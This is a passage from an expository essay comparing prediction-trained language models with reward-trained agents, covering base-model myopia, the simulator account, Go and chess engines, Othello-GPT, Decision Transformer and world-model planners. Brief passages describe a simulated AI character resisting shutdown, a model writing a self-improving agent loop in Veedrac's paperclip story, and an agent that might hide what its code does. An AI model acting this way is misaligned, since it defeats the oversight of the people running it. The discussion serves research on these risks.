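The last two terms add up to 11 nats whatever q is, because each letter was written before training began. The best q is therefore 0.5, the true frequency.

Now change the procedure. The program samples the name from the model, lets the letter continue from there, and scores the model only on how well it predicts the rest. The expected loss becomes

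$$L'(q) = 2q + 20(1-q)$$

This is lowest at q = 1, so the model would learn to write "Dear Sir" every time. The training now scores the consequences of the model's output, so it favours outputs that make the model's own task easier. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls ordinary base-model training "consequence-blind" because the training data don't depend on the model's outputs.

We can use the same comparison to answer the objection that log loss is itself a reward. Log loss can be written that way if each set of probabilities is an action and the logarithm of the probability given to the true token is its reward. Training then increases the total reward. But in this version of the reinforcement learning loop, actions never affect the next state. Log loss measures accuracy, whereas reward in the usual loop depends on the effects of actions, and the letters show that the two can favour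 different behaviour. Calling both "reward" would hide the dependence on effects that gives an agent reasons to influence the world.

A model can still think ahead after consequence-blind training. To predict a strong player's next chess move, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply. Transformers also do some computation early that is useful only for later tokens. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites research in which models retrieved facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as its name appeared, although the next word was almost certainly "is".

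The post also describes informal experiments at Conjecture with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the training pressure to prepare for later tokens did little harm to the smallest model, but did more harm to larger ones. The post gives no figures, so this is weak evidence. In any case, preparing for the next part of a text is different from choosing a text that will be easy to predict, and only preparing improves the score.

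One gap in the argument is that the training data may depend on the model after all. More and more text on the web comes from language models, and it's unclear what a model should predict when the text depends on its own predictions. The post also reports that larger base models often produce text suggesting that a language model is writing it. Some commenters doubted this and asked for a reproducible test.

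The other gap is between what training favours and what a network learns. A system trained on reward may not want reward, just as one trained on prediction may not be a pure predictor inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against dismissing AI as mere prediction, because humans are predictors of their next sense data at the same level that AIs are next-token predictors. If that is right, the training task doesn't limit what a network can become or guarantee that it has no goals. Janus's argument removes one reason to expect a base model to develop goals about its own predictions, but it can't rule out such goals.

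The characters can do the things that training doesn't encourage in the model itself. Science fiction is full of AI systems that resist being switched off, so a suitable prompt can make the model play one. Shanahan and colleagues admit that if that character can send emails, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

### What "simulator" overstates

In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) state a much stronger version of the simulator account. Their simulator hypothesis is that a text predictor optimised strongly enough will simulate the causal processes that produced the text. To predict a conversation, for example, the model may need to simulate the speakers' thoughts.

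Predicting text can be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page on which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer probably started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor sees 8633 first and has to find its factors. Simulating the writer step by step doesn't help, because the writer never had to factor the number.

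There are 21 two-digit primes, so a model that can't factorise and gives each of them the same probability has a loss of about 3 nats on the first factor. If the smaller prime always comes first, a model that can factorise has almost no loss. Training on prediction therefore favours learning to factorise, although writing the list requires only multiplication. Yudkowsky expects GPT models to fail when the primes are very large, in which case the loss would stay high.

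This example is still consistent with a weaker version of the simulator account, in which sampling from the model simulates how a text develops. The text so far is the state, and the model is the rule for the next step. The network could carry out that step by arithmetic, recall or a rough rule of thumb. We can still make a useful first guess about a base model's behaviour by asking what sort of document the text so far most likely comes from, and how such a document would continue. But this doesn't tell us how well the network will do at the parts that require calculation, and it's less reliable for text unlike anything in the training data.

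Yudkowsky uses the example of the primes to argue that better prediction keeps requiring more skill beyond the human level. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experimental outcome that the scientists may not have been able to predict. A songwriter can spend an hour on a verse, while the model has a fixed number of computing steps to predict each word. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting exactly which mistake a particular person will make takes a lot of knowledge about that person.

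He concludes that the task is harder than being a human. Some commenters object that being a human isn't a task with a fixed difficulty, since humans could also do better at most things they attempt. This seems right, but it doesn't affect the narrower conclusion that the writers' own abilities set no upper limit on what training favours, because better-than-human predictions would still reduce the loss.

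This weakens the argument by Silver and colleagues that human data limits a predictor to roughly what humans can do. What matters is how much the text reveals about the world, which can be more than any one writer knew. However, a reason to learn something doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. A base model also doesn't automatically use its full ability when it generates text. If it can predict exactly which blunder a beginner will make in a chess game, then playing that beginner means making the blunder. To get better moves, the user needs a prompt that calls for a better player, and the model has to know how such a player would move. (Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from recorded behaviour and a requested return, is one attempt to solve this.)

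### Dangerous output from a system without goals

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) argues that a predictor can be dangerous even if it has no goals. Veedrac imagines a text predictor with better intuition than any human, but no memory and only about ten seconds' worth of thought at a time. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online.

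The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a few lines of code that prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run those programs. In Veedrac's story, running the code could lead to a growing network of programs that improve and coordinate each other to get paperclips. The model has no interest in paperclips. It writes the code because its prompt describes a smart and helpful system, and such a system would know that language models can write useful programs.

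The first half of the story is realistic. Developers now build agents much like this, using a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out its outputs. A safety argument based only on the model's goals therefore leaves out part of the system, because a short script can supply the goal.

The second half is less convincing because Veedrac shows only that a few lines of code might grow into a capable agent, not that they would. It is also in tension with how base models work, since log loss favours answers that people would plausibly write, and most people who need paperclips buy them. Veedrac calls it "pure coincidence" that building a self-improving agent is such a good answer, and grants that nothing trained the model to give answers so much better than those it learned from. To do so, a base model would have to extrapolate from its prompt to an adviser more effective than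 any in its data.

That could happen, since under Janus's thesis a character can be as skilled as the model's power permits. But training a model to be helpful pushes it towards effective answers much more directly, and the model in the story has had some of this training. The argument therefore applies more strongly to assistants than to pure base models.

In the story, a predictor without goals still has one safety advantage. The user can read the code and decide not to run it, and the model will not try to change the user's mind for reasons of its own. An agent that wanted the code to run might hide what the code does. The advantage is lost if nobody reads the code, or if the character the model is playing wants the code to run.

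### Base models and today's assistants

Base models are a good test of the constructive claim that intelligent systems need reward in their training, because they are trained only to predict text. They can translate, write simple programs, and play characters who bargain and plan, so these abilities don't require reward in a system's own training. Planning reliably over many steps is harder than writing a plausible plan, and may still require such reward.

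The assistants that people use are no longer pure base models. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues noted that companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and wrote that this can make the chatbots less harmful but also less creative. That year, Bereska and Gavves did not count GPT-4 as a GPT in their sense because of its further training. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that by 2024 the question of what a model trained only on human text could do was only of academic interest.

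Researchers still study pretrained models as simulators of people, for example in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation (2026)*. But the record scores that companies announced in 2025 and 2026 for mathematics, coding and computer use came from systems with post-training, so they don't measure what prediction achieved alone. A fairer measurement compares the same model before and after reward training.

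Even that comparison is becoming less clear-cut. The training data of a base model made in 2026 probably contains a great deal of text by earlier assistants trained with reward, including their worked solutions to problems. The model may solve a problem step by step because it learned to predict those solutions. Reward therefore probably helped to produce some of the text it learned from, even though its own training used no reward.

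## Board games: predictors and reward-trained players compared

Board games allow a cleaner comparison between prediction and reward than text does, because both kinds of system can play the same game and the result is clear. The Elo scale turns these results into ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

### Predicting professionals and beating them

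In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had learned first from human experts' moves and then by reinforcement learning from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) reported that the new program started from random play and went on to beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. In each position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore about 1,600 continuations before choosing a move. As in AlphaZero, the only reward comes from the result of the game. The network then learns to predict the moves the search favoured and the winner. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to predict.

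The network in this reward maximiser learns by prediction, and its loss on moves is a form of log loss. Reward affects the network through its training data, because a search for winning moves chose the moves it learns to predict, using estimates learned from the results of earlier games. A network trained on human games can use the same loss, but it predicts the moves people played.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared a Go player trained by self-play with a similar player whose network was trained on amateur games from an online server. The two networks had the same architecture. After three days of training, the network trained on human games correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, and the self-play network predicted 49.0%. But the self-play player was beating the other player within the first 24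 hours of training.

Suppose, for example, that in some position 60% of professionals play move A and 40% play move B, and that B wins slightly more often. The network with the best prediction accuracy picks A and matches the professional's move 60% of the time, while the network that wins more games picks B and matches it 40% of the time. If a quarter of all positions were like this and the networks agreed everywhere else, the better player's accuracy would be five points lower, about the gap in the experiment.

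Accuracy also counts every move equally, although most moves matter little. A network loses accuracy when it picks a different but equally good move, and gains accuracy when it copies a common mistake that loses the game. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had never played, so scoring its moves against human games could not count those sequences as correct.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3% of professional moves, but it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human data, had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. At least in Go, then, training on reward worked without starting from human examples, though the program still needed the rules of the game to simulate moves and score finished positions.

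According to a table in the paper, the self-play network predicted the winners of professional games with an error of 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, although it had not been trained on any human games. The manuscript's main text gives the opposite result. If the table is right, the self-play network was better at predicting who would win but worse at predicting people's next moves.

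Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. The larger version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it just played the move its network ranked highest. The lower rating is slightly below that of the first published version of AlphaGo.

Imitating people and beating them are still separate training goals in chess. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, used one network design for both but trained it separately for each. Their Maia-3, which learned from online games between humans, predicts 57.1% of human moves. In the same test, the general language model GPT-3.5 reached 53.7%, more than the 52.0% of Maia-2, an earlier model built to predict human moves. For playing strength, they put the design into Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and trained it on the engine's games against itself. Leela gained over 100 Elo points and beat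 Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, in tournaments.

### Learning chess from an engine's evaluations

A predictor can play much better if it predicts something more useful than human moves. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. To play, their program runs the transformer on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

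The program applies the simple rule from the coin example to a much harder game. It never plays training games or looks ahead. At fast chess on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

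They also ran a tournament between their transformer and several engines, with these ratings:

| Player | Learned from | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | Self-play | No | 1992 |
| Transformer | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 |
| Leela, value network only | Self-play | No | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per move | Earlier Stockfish's estimates | Yes | 2711 |
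| Leela | Self-play | Yes | 2858 |

Without search, the predictor beats one network trained by self-play and loses to another. The networks differ in size, inputs and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that a predictor can play at a similar level to networks trained to win. The predictor remains about 400 points below the engine it learned from, and Ruoss and colleagues think the method is unlikely to do significantly better than that engine.

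The transformer needed no reward in its own training, but it learned from the estimates of Stockfish, which people had built to search for the move that leads to the best result. Those estimates come from pursuing a goal, so learning from them is different from learning from a neutral record of the world.

The program also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. It counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so it rated a mate in three no higher than a mate in five. Because it had no memory of a plan, it could keep switching between winning lines and end up with a draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the program's top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, so the published ratings include a little help from Stockfish. A player rewarded only for the final result might also be indifferent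 between a fast and a slow win, but it would lose reward if it never completed the win.

One of these transformers is still a strong opponent. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a newer chess transformer, rates it at 2,584, the highest of the searchless opponents in that paper. Search adds far more strength in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), where a network trained by self-play rose from 1,658 to 3,251 when it could search 100,000 times per move. The two papers use different pools of opponents, so their ratings are mainly useful for comparisons within each paper.

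Adding reward to a network that already imitates strong play has had modest effects so far. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a Leela network trained to predict the moves favoured by a search. They then trained it through self-play without search, rewarding wins and draws. After about two thousand training steps, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. When they trained it on puzzles alone, it improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points, so what they rewarded mattered more than whether they used reward.

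Most of the newly solved puzzles were near misses. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the right move was its second choice. The reward training promoted such moves, but it recovered no solution to which the original network had given less than about 5%. This fits Roitblat's objection that reward selects among behaviours a system already produces. However, the training method deliberately kept the network close to its original preferences, so it was a poor test of whether reward can find something new. AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, is a much better one. (Researchers ask the same question about the reward training of language models.)

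### How an imitator can beat everyone it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained to imitate human chess games can play better than the people in them. It trained transformers to predict the text of online games, one character at a time. The text included the moves and the result but no board, rules or player ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500.

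The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their data, but only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature. This setting controls how strongly the program favours likely outputs. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. It therefore samples from the unchanged prediction at T = 1 and almost always picks the most likely option near T = 0.

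For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, setting T = 0.5 raises the simulator's chance of guessing heads from 70% to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. It then guesses correctly 64% of the time instead of 58%. Near T = 0, it always guesses heads, like the reward maximiser.

In chess, lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each play the same three positions many times. Ana always blunders in the first, Ben in the second and Cleo in the third, and each finds the best move in the other two. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so at T = 1 it plays exactly as well as each of them. Near T = 0, it picks the best move every time, because two of the three players always find it.

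Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every player is equally likely to have made each move, an imitator that samples at T = 1 can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of theirs. They also prove that an imitator sampling at a low temperature can beat a single player whose mistakes are random. That player's most common move is still the best one, and a low temperature favours the most common move.

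In the experiments, the gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by over 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but lose games through occasional blunders that others wouldn't have made.

The vote fails when most players share a mistake, and lowering the temperature then makes the model repeat that mistake more often. Suppose Ana and Ben fall into the same trap in a fourth position. Sampling at T = 1 would find the right move a third of the time, but near T = 0 the model would always fall into the trap.

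This may be why the model trained on players up to 1500 didn't exceed them. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in the stronger players' moves, and suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, while a 1500 player isn't just a noisy version of a 2000 player. Most 1500 players lack the knowledge that separates them from 2000 players, and a vote among them can't supply it. Zhang and colleagues say the effect gives no evidence of solutions that human experts couldn't devise.

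Imitators can exceed their sources in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text by simulated experts about an invented world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones.

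A model can also do well if experts write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on each topic then comes from people who understand it. It may also combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, if one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, a model could learn to name the person's country of birth. Unlike a vote, combining knowledge this way could produce an answer that nobody in the data gave. The model still depends on the data containing the facts it needs to combine, whereas AlphaGo Zero could generate new games to find out what worked.

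### What the objective leaves out

We can also compare what these systems learn about the game, besides how well they play. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network to predict the next move in Othello games. Its only input was the list of squares played in each game. Most of their work used 20 million games of random legal moves.

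The network, known as Othello-GPT, learned to name legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Memorising games can't explain this. When the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the trained network still made almost no errors on those games.

To test whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, the researchers trained a second, small network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from Othello-GPT's internal state. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. A probe could pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal state until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

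Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler probe could read the board if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black or white. The network represented the board this way, which suited its task because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

Othello-GPT learned all this without learning to play well, because random games contain no information about good play. A reward maximiser can do the opposite and play optimally without learning how the game works. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines a version of Othello in which the first player can press a button marked "win". An agent that learns to press it at once gets the highest possible reward without knowing anything about discs, flips or corners.

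With large networks, training probably stops long before the agent reaches the perfect policy, and a network that already knows a lot probably won't forget all of it. But small systems built for a single task may well drop what they don't need. The endgame tables that chess programs use list the result of every position with only a few pieces left, and they are perfect without containing any concept of a pin or a fork.

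The thought experiment raises the same problem for predictors. If every game in the data consisted of someone pressing the button, Othello-GPT would learn only to predict button presses. It learned to track the board because random games reach a huge variety of positions, and predicting legal moves in all of them requires knowing where the discs are.

DeepMind's MuZero uses a model shaped by reward. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without having the rules available to its search, so it had to learn its own model of what follows from each move. MuZero trains this model only to predict rewards, the value of the position, and the moves its search will favour, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the board. It can treat two positions as the same if these three things are always the same for both.

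In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model could predict how well other policies would do, using small control tasks and a video game. The model's predictions were worse for policies that differed from those MuZero had learned from, which limits how much MuZero can improve by planning with it. In practice, MuZero's search mostly considers moves that its policy already favours, and the model is more accurate for those.

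Part of this weakness comes from the data rather than from reward. A model trained to predict every detail of the screen would also contain little information about actions missing from its training data. But its training would favour recording details that don't affect the present reward, and someone could use these later for a different task.

### When an agent must know its world

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They show that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out an approximate model of its environment from its choices. An agent without this knowledge couldn't perform that well.

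In the proof, we test what the agent knows by giving it goals. Suppose one of its actions is to toss the bent coin, and we want to find out whether it knows how often heads comes up. We ask it to toss the coin ten times and choose between two goals, "at most k heads" and "more than k heads", announcing its choice with its first action. An agent that always picks the likelier goal will choose "more than 6" (65% likely) when k = 6, but "at most 7" (62% likely) when k = 7. From this switch alone, we can tell that the agent acts as if heads came up between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 tosses, the same method narrows the range to about one percentage point.

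An observer can repeat this for every action in every state, and the result is a world model. It gets more accurate as the goals get longer and as the agent gets closer to the best possible success rate. The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states and rules that don't change.
- It can get from any state to any other.
- It succeeds at every goal in a large family, up to some number of steps, nearly as often as any agent could.

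The result depends mostly on the last condition. The family includes goals such as making a particular event happen at most seven times in ten attempts, and it's hard to see how an agent could choose well between such goals without knowing the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, since these agents need to know which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

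The button and the theorem are therefore compatible. An agent whose only goal is to win can do so perfectly by pressing "win". If we also ask it to lose by two discs, or to take all four corners before its opponent has ten discs, the button is useless and the agent has to know how Othello works. MuZero has one reward per game, so its model can leave out whatever doesn't affect that reward. Kim and Lee's AIQI does well without a world model, but it also maximises a single reward, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

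The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a model only in the sense that one can be recovered from its choices. It doesn't show that the network stores the model in a form that a probe could find, as Othello-GPT does. The theorem also applies regardless of how the agent became competent. Training with rewards for thousands of different goals could produce such an agent, and so could combining a predictor with a good planner. In either case the agent would need to know its environment, which weakens the hope that a general agent could rely on trained habits alone. For versions of the reward-is-enough hypothesis that rely on one simple reward, this means the reward will produce broad knowledge only if earning it requires achieving many different goals along the way, as Silver and Sutton expect of the real world.

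## Decision Transformer and world-model planners: getting action from a predictor

The chess transformer that learned from Stockfish could choose good moves because its training data included an estimate of the value of every legal move. Most recordings of behaviour lack such estimates. A log of a robot's movements, for example, records what happened after the actions the robot took, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

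We can get useful actions from a predictor trained on such recordings in two main ways. We can have it predict what a successful agent would do next, or we can have it predict the results of several possible actions and then pick the action whose predicted result we like best.

### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tried asking for success. Their system learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. It works like this:

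1. A program labels each step of each recording with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If a short game gave rewards of 3, 0 and 4, the labels are 7, 4 and 4.
2. A GPT-style transformer learns to predict each action from the return-to-go, the current state and the steps before it.
3. To make the system act, the user enters the return they want. The transformer predicts the action that would come next in a recording with that return, and the program carries it out.
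4. The program subtracts the reward it has just received from the requested return, and the transformer predicts the next action.

This training doesn't favour good recordings over bad ones, so a user who asks for a low return should get poor play. The requested return works like a prompt that specifies which character a base model should simulate.

In one demonstration, the training data were random walks on a network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from a goal. When given the highest possible return from each point as a target, the system produced the shortest paths to the goal, although none of the walks in the data had been directed towards it.

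In a harder test with three rooms, the agent had to pick up a key in the first, cross the second, and reach a door in the third, where it got a reward only if it had the key. After learning from 10,000 recordings of random behaviour, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for plain imitation and 13.3% for Conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading reward-based method for offline data. CQL did poorly because it has to pass the value of reaching the door back, step by step, to picking up the key.

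On nine data sets of simulated walking robots, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Decision Transformer was comparable to CQL on three of the four Atari games tested and far behind on the fourth.

However, Chen and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, imitating only the best 10% of the data. Its average score on eight robot data sets was 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. Much of Decision Transformer's success on these tasks may therefore come from imitating the good recordings. The simple method did far worse than Decision Transformer on Atari, where there was less data, so the transformer apparently learned something useful from the bad recordings there.

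Requesting a higher return than any in the data is unreliable. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the achieved return follows the requested one up to about the highest return in the data, then drops sharply. Chen and colleagues did see some improvement beyond that point in the Atari game Seaquest.

### When the recordings were lucky

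Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance, and action B always gives 6. We have 1,000 recordings, half of each action. About 250 of them end with a return of 10, and the agent chose A in every one. A Decision Transformer trained on these recordings and given a target return of 10 will therefore choose A, which gives 0 on average, rather than B, which gives 6.

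More data wouldn't help, because the transformer has predicted correctly. Agents who got 10 did choose A, but asking for 10 leaves out the 250 recordings in which the same choice lost 10. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that this problem didn't show up in the usual tests because their environments were nearly deterministic, so an action that worked once would work again.

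In this example, the user could get B by asking for 6, but only if they already knew that 6 was the best achievable average. In other cases no request works. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show why with Bayes' rule. With unlimited data, the probability that the model gives to action a in state s, when the user asks for return g, is

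$$P(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where β is the policy of whoever made the recordings. The model starts from that person's habits and reweights them by how often each action led to the requested return. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the person chose the good action only 10% of the time. Then 9% of the recordings are wins with the good action and another 9% are wins with the bad one. Asked for a win, the model chooses each action half the time and wins 50% of its games instead of 90%.

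A reward maximiser would do better with the same recordings by comparing the average return of each action. Choosing well requires predicting the outcome of each action, but Decision Transformer predicts which action goes with a given outcome.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that asking for a return works under three conditions:

- The requested return is common enough in the data. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of recordings achieve it.
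- The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the chance of an unusual result is at most ε.
- The request stays consistent, which means that it falls by the amount of each reward received.

The average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. If nothing is random, ε is 0 and the system gets exactly what the user asked for. But a little randomness can matter a lot when the requested return is rare. With ε and α both at 0.01, the bound is slightly more than H², which guarantees nothing because the return can't exceed H anyway.

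High returns are often rare. If the best result takes twenty good choices in a row, and the people recorded make each one 10% of the time, the whole sequence turns up once in 10²⁰ recordings. A method that learns the value of individual steps needs examples of each good choice, but not all twenty in the same recording.

This is also why Decision Transformer struggles to combine parts of different recordings, which is called stitching. For example, two roads might lead to a bridge, one with a reward of 5 and the other with none. Beyond the bridge, turning left gives a reward of 10 and turning right gives none. One recording takes the rewarded road and turns right, for a return of 5. Another takes the unrewarded road and turns left, for a return of 10. The best route would have a return of 15, but no recording has that return, and asking for 10 produces the route with the unrewarded road. A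 method that works backwards learns that the bridge is worth 10, so it takes the rewarded road and then turns left. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give evidence that systems like Decision Transformer can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this "the central limitation" and devotes a section to later versions that try to fix it.

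Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER to fix the problem of luck. It sorts the recordings into groups and replaces each recording's return with its group's average. In the gamble, recordings of A would form one group, with an average of 0, and recordings of B another, with an average of 6. A request for 6 then leads to B, and the user has no reason to request 10 because no group has that average.

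The groups are hard to find because sorting by return would again separate the lucky recordings from the unlucky ones. ESPER therefore trains two networks against each other. One predicts what the environment will do next, using the group label as one input. The other assigns the labels and is penalised for labels that make this prediction easier. This discourages a label such as "won the gamble", which reveals how the gamble turned out, but not a label that reflects only what the agent chose.

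| Task (best possible average is 1) | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER still trains its policy by prediction and takes the goal as an input. But it works by reintroducing the average return, the quantity a reward maximiser would have used.

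### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Imitation can also fail when the model isn't conditioned on a return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes how a sequence model can treat its own choices as evidence about the world.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of this expert, which include the choice and the result but not what the expert knew.

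The model now has to act. In the first step it picks a box, and since the expert opened each box half the time, it picks at random. Say it picks box 1. In the second step it predicts what is inside. In the recordings, whenever someone opened box 1, the prize was there:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opened 1}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1$$

So the model gives the prize a probability of 1, when the correct probability is 1/2. If the prize is worth 10 and the frog nothing, a planner that relied on this prediction would refuse a guaranteed payment of 6 for leaving the box closed.

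The expert's choice was good evidence because the expert's knowledge caused it. The model's random choice has no connection with where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues correct the calculation with the do-operator, a notation from the theory of causation for an action that someone sets from outside. It removes the influence of the prize's location on the choice:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = P(\text{prize in 1}) = 0.5$$

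After opening the box, the model may learn from what it finds there. It just may not learn anything from having chosen that box.

The error can build up over many steps. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating the expert plays machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best by three. But the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss. In the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show, this model settled on a wrong machine twice, while the corrected model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

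(One's own choice is sometimes real evidence, as in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself.)

Ortega and colleagues argue that asking for a return involves the same error. The user picks the number 10, but the model treats it as evidence that the gamble will pay off. They also apply the argument to language models, whose replies become part of the context. A model that guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers may then treat the guess as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

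The correction can be built into training if the expert is available. The model chooses an action, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model had assigned to the expert's action. Training on recordings alone can't do this, because they don't show how the expert would have reacted to the model's choices. Ortega and colleagues called that case an open problem. The error does little harm when the observations reveal what the expert knew, for example if the boxes are made of glass.

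### Planning towards a picture

A world model avoids the problem with the gamble by predicting what follows from each action. It can learn this without rewards, and the goal can be set later. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with robot arms at Meta.

The first stage of training used more than a million hours of internet video. The network received videos with parts missing and learned to predict a summary of the missing parts. This summary was a long list of numbers, which the network also learned to compute. Predicting summaries instead of pixels lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

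These videos don't show which actions caused what. In the second stage, a smaller network learned to predict the summary of the next video frame from the current frame and a movement of the robot's arm. It trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It received no rewards and no information about which task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded.

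To give the finished system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the movements that minimise

$$\text{cost}(\text{movements}) = \lVert \text{predicted summary after the movements} - \text{summary of the goal picture} \rVert$$

The planner tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, tries 800 more that resemble them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

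Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that also accepts images of the goal but learned by imitation.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
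| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

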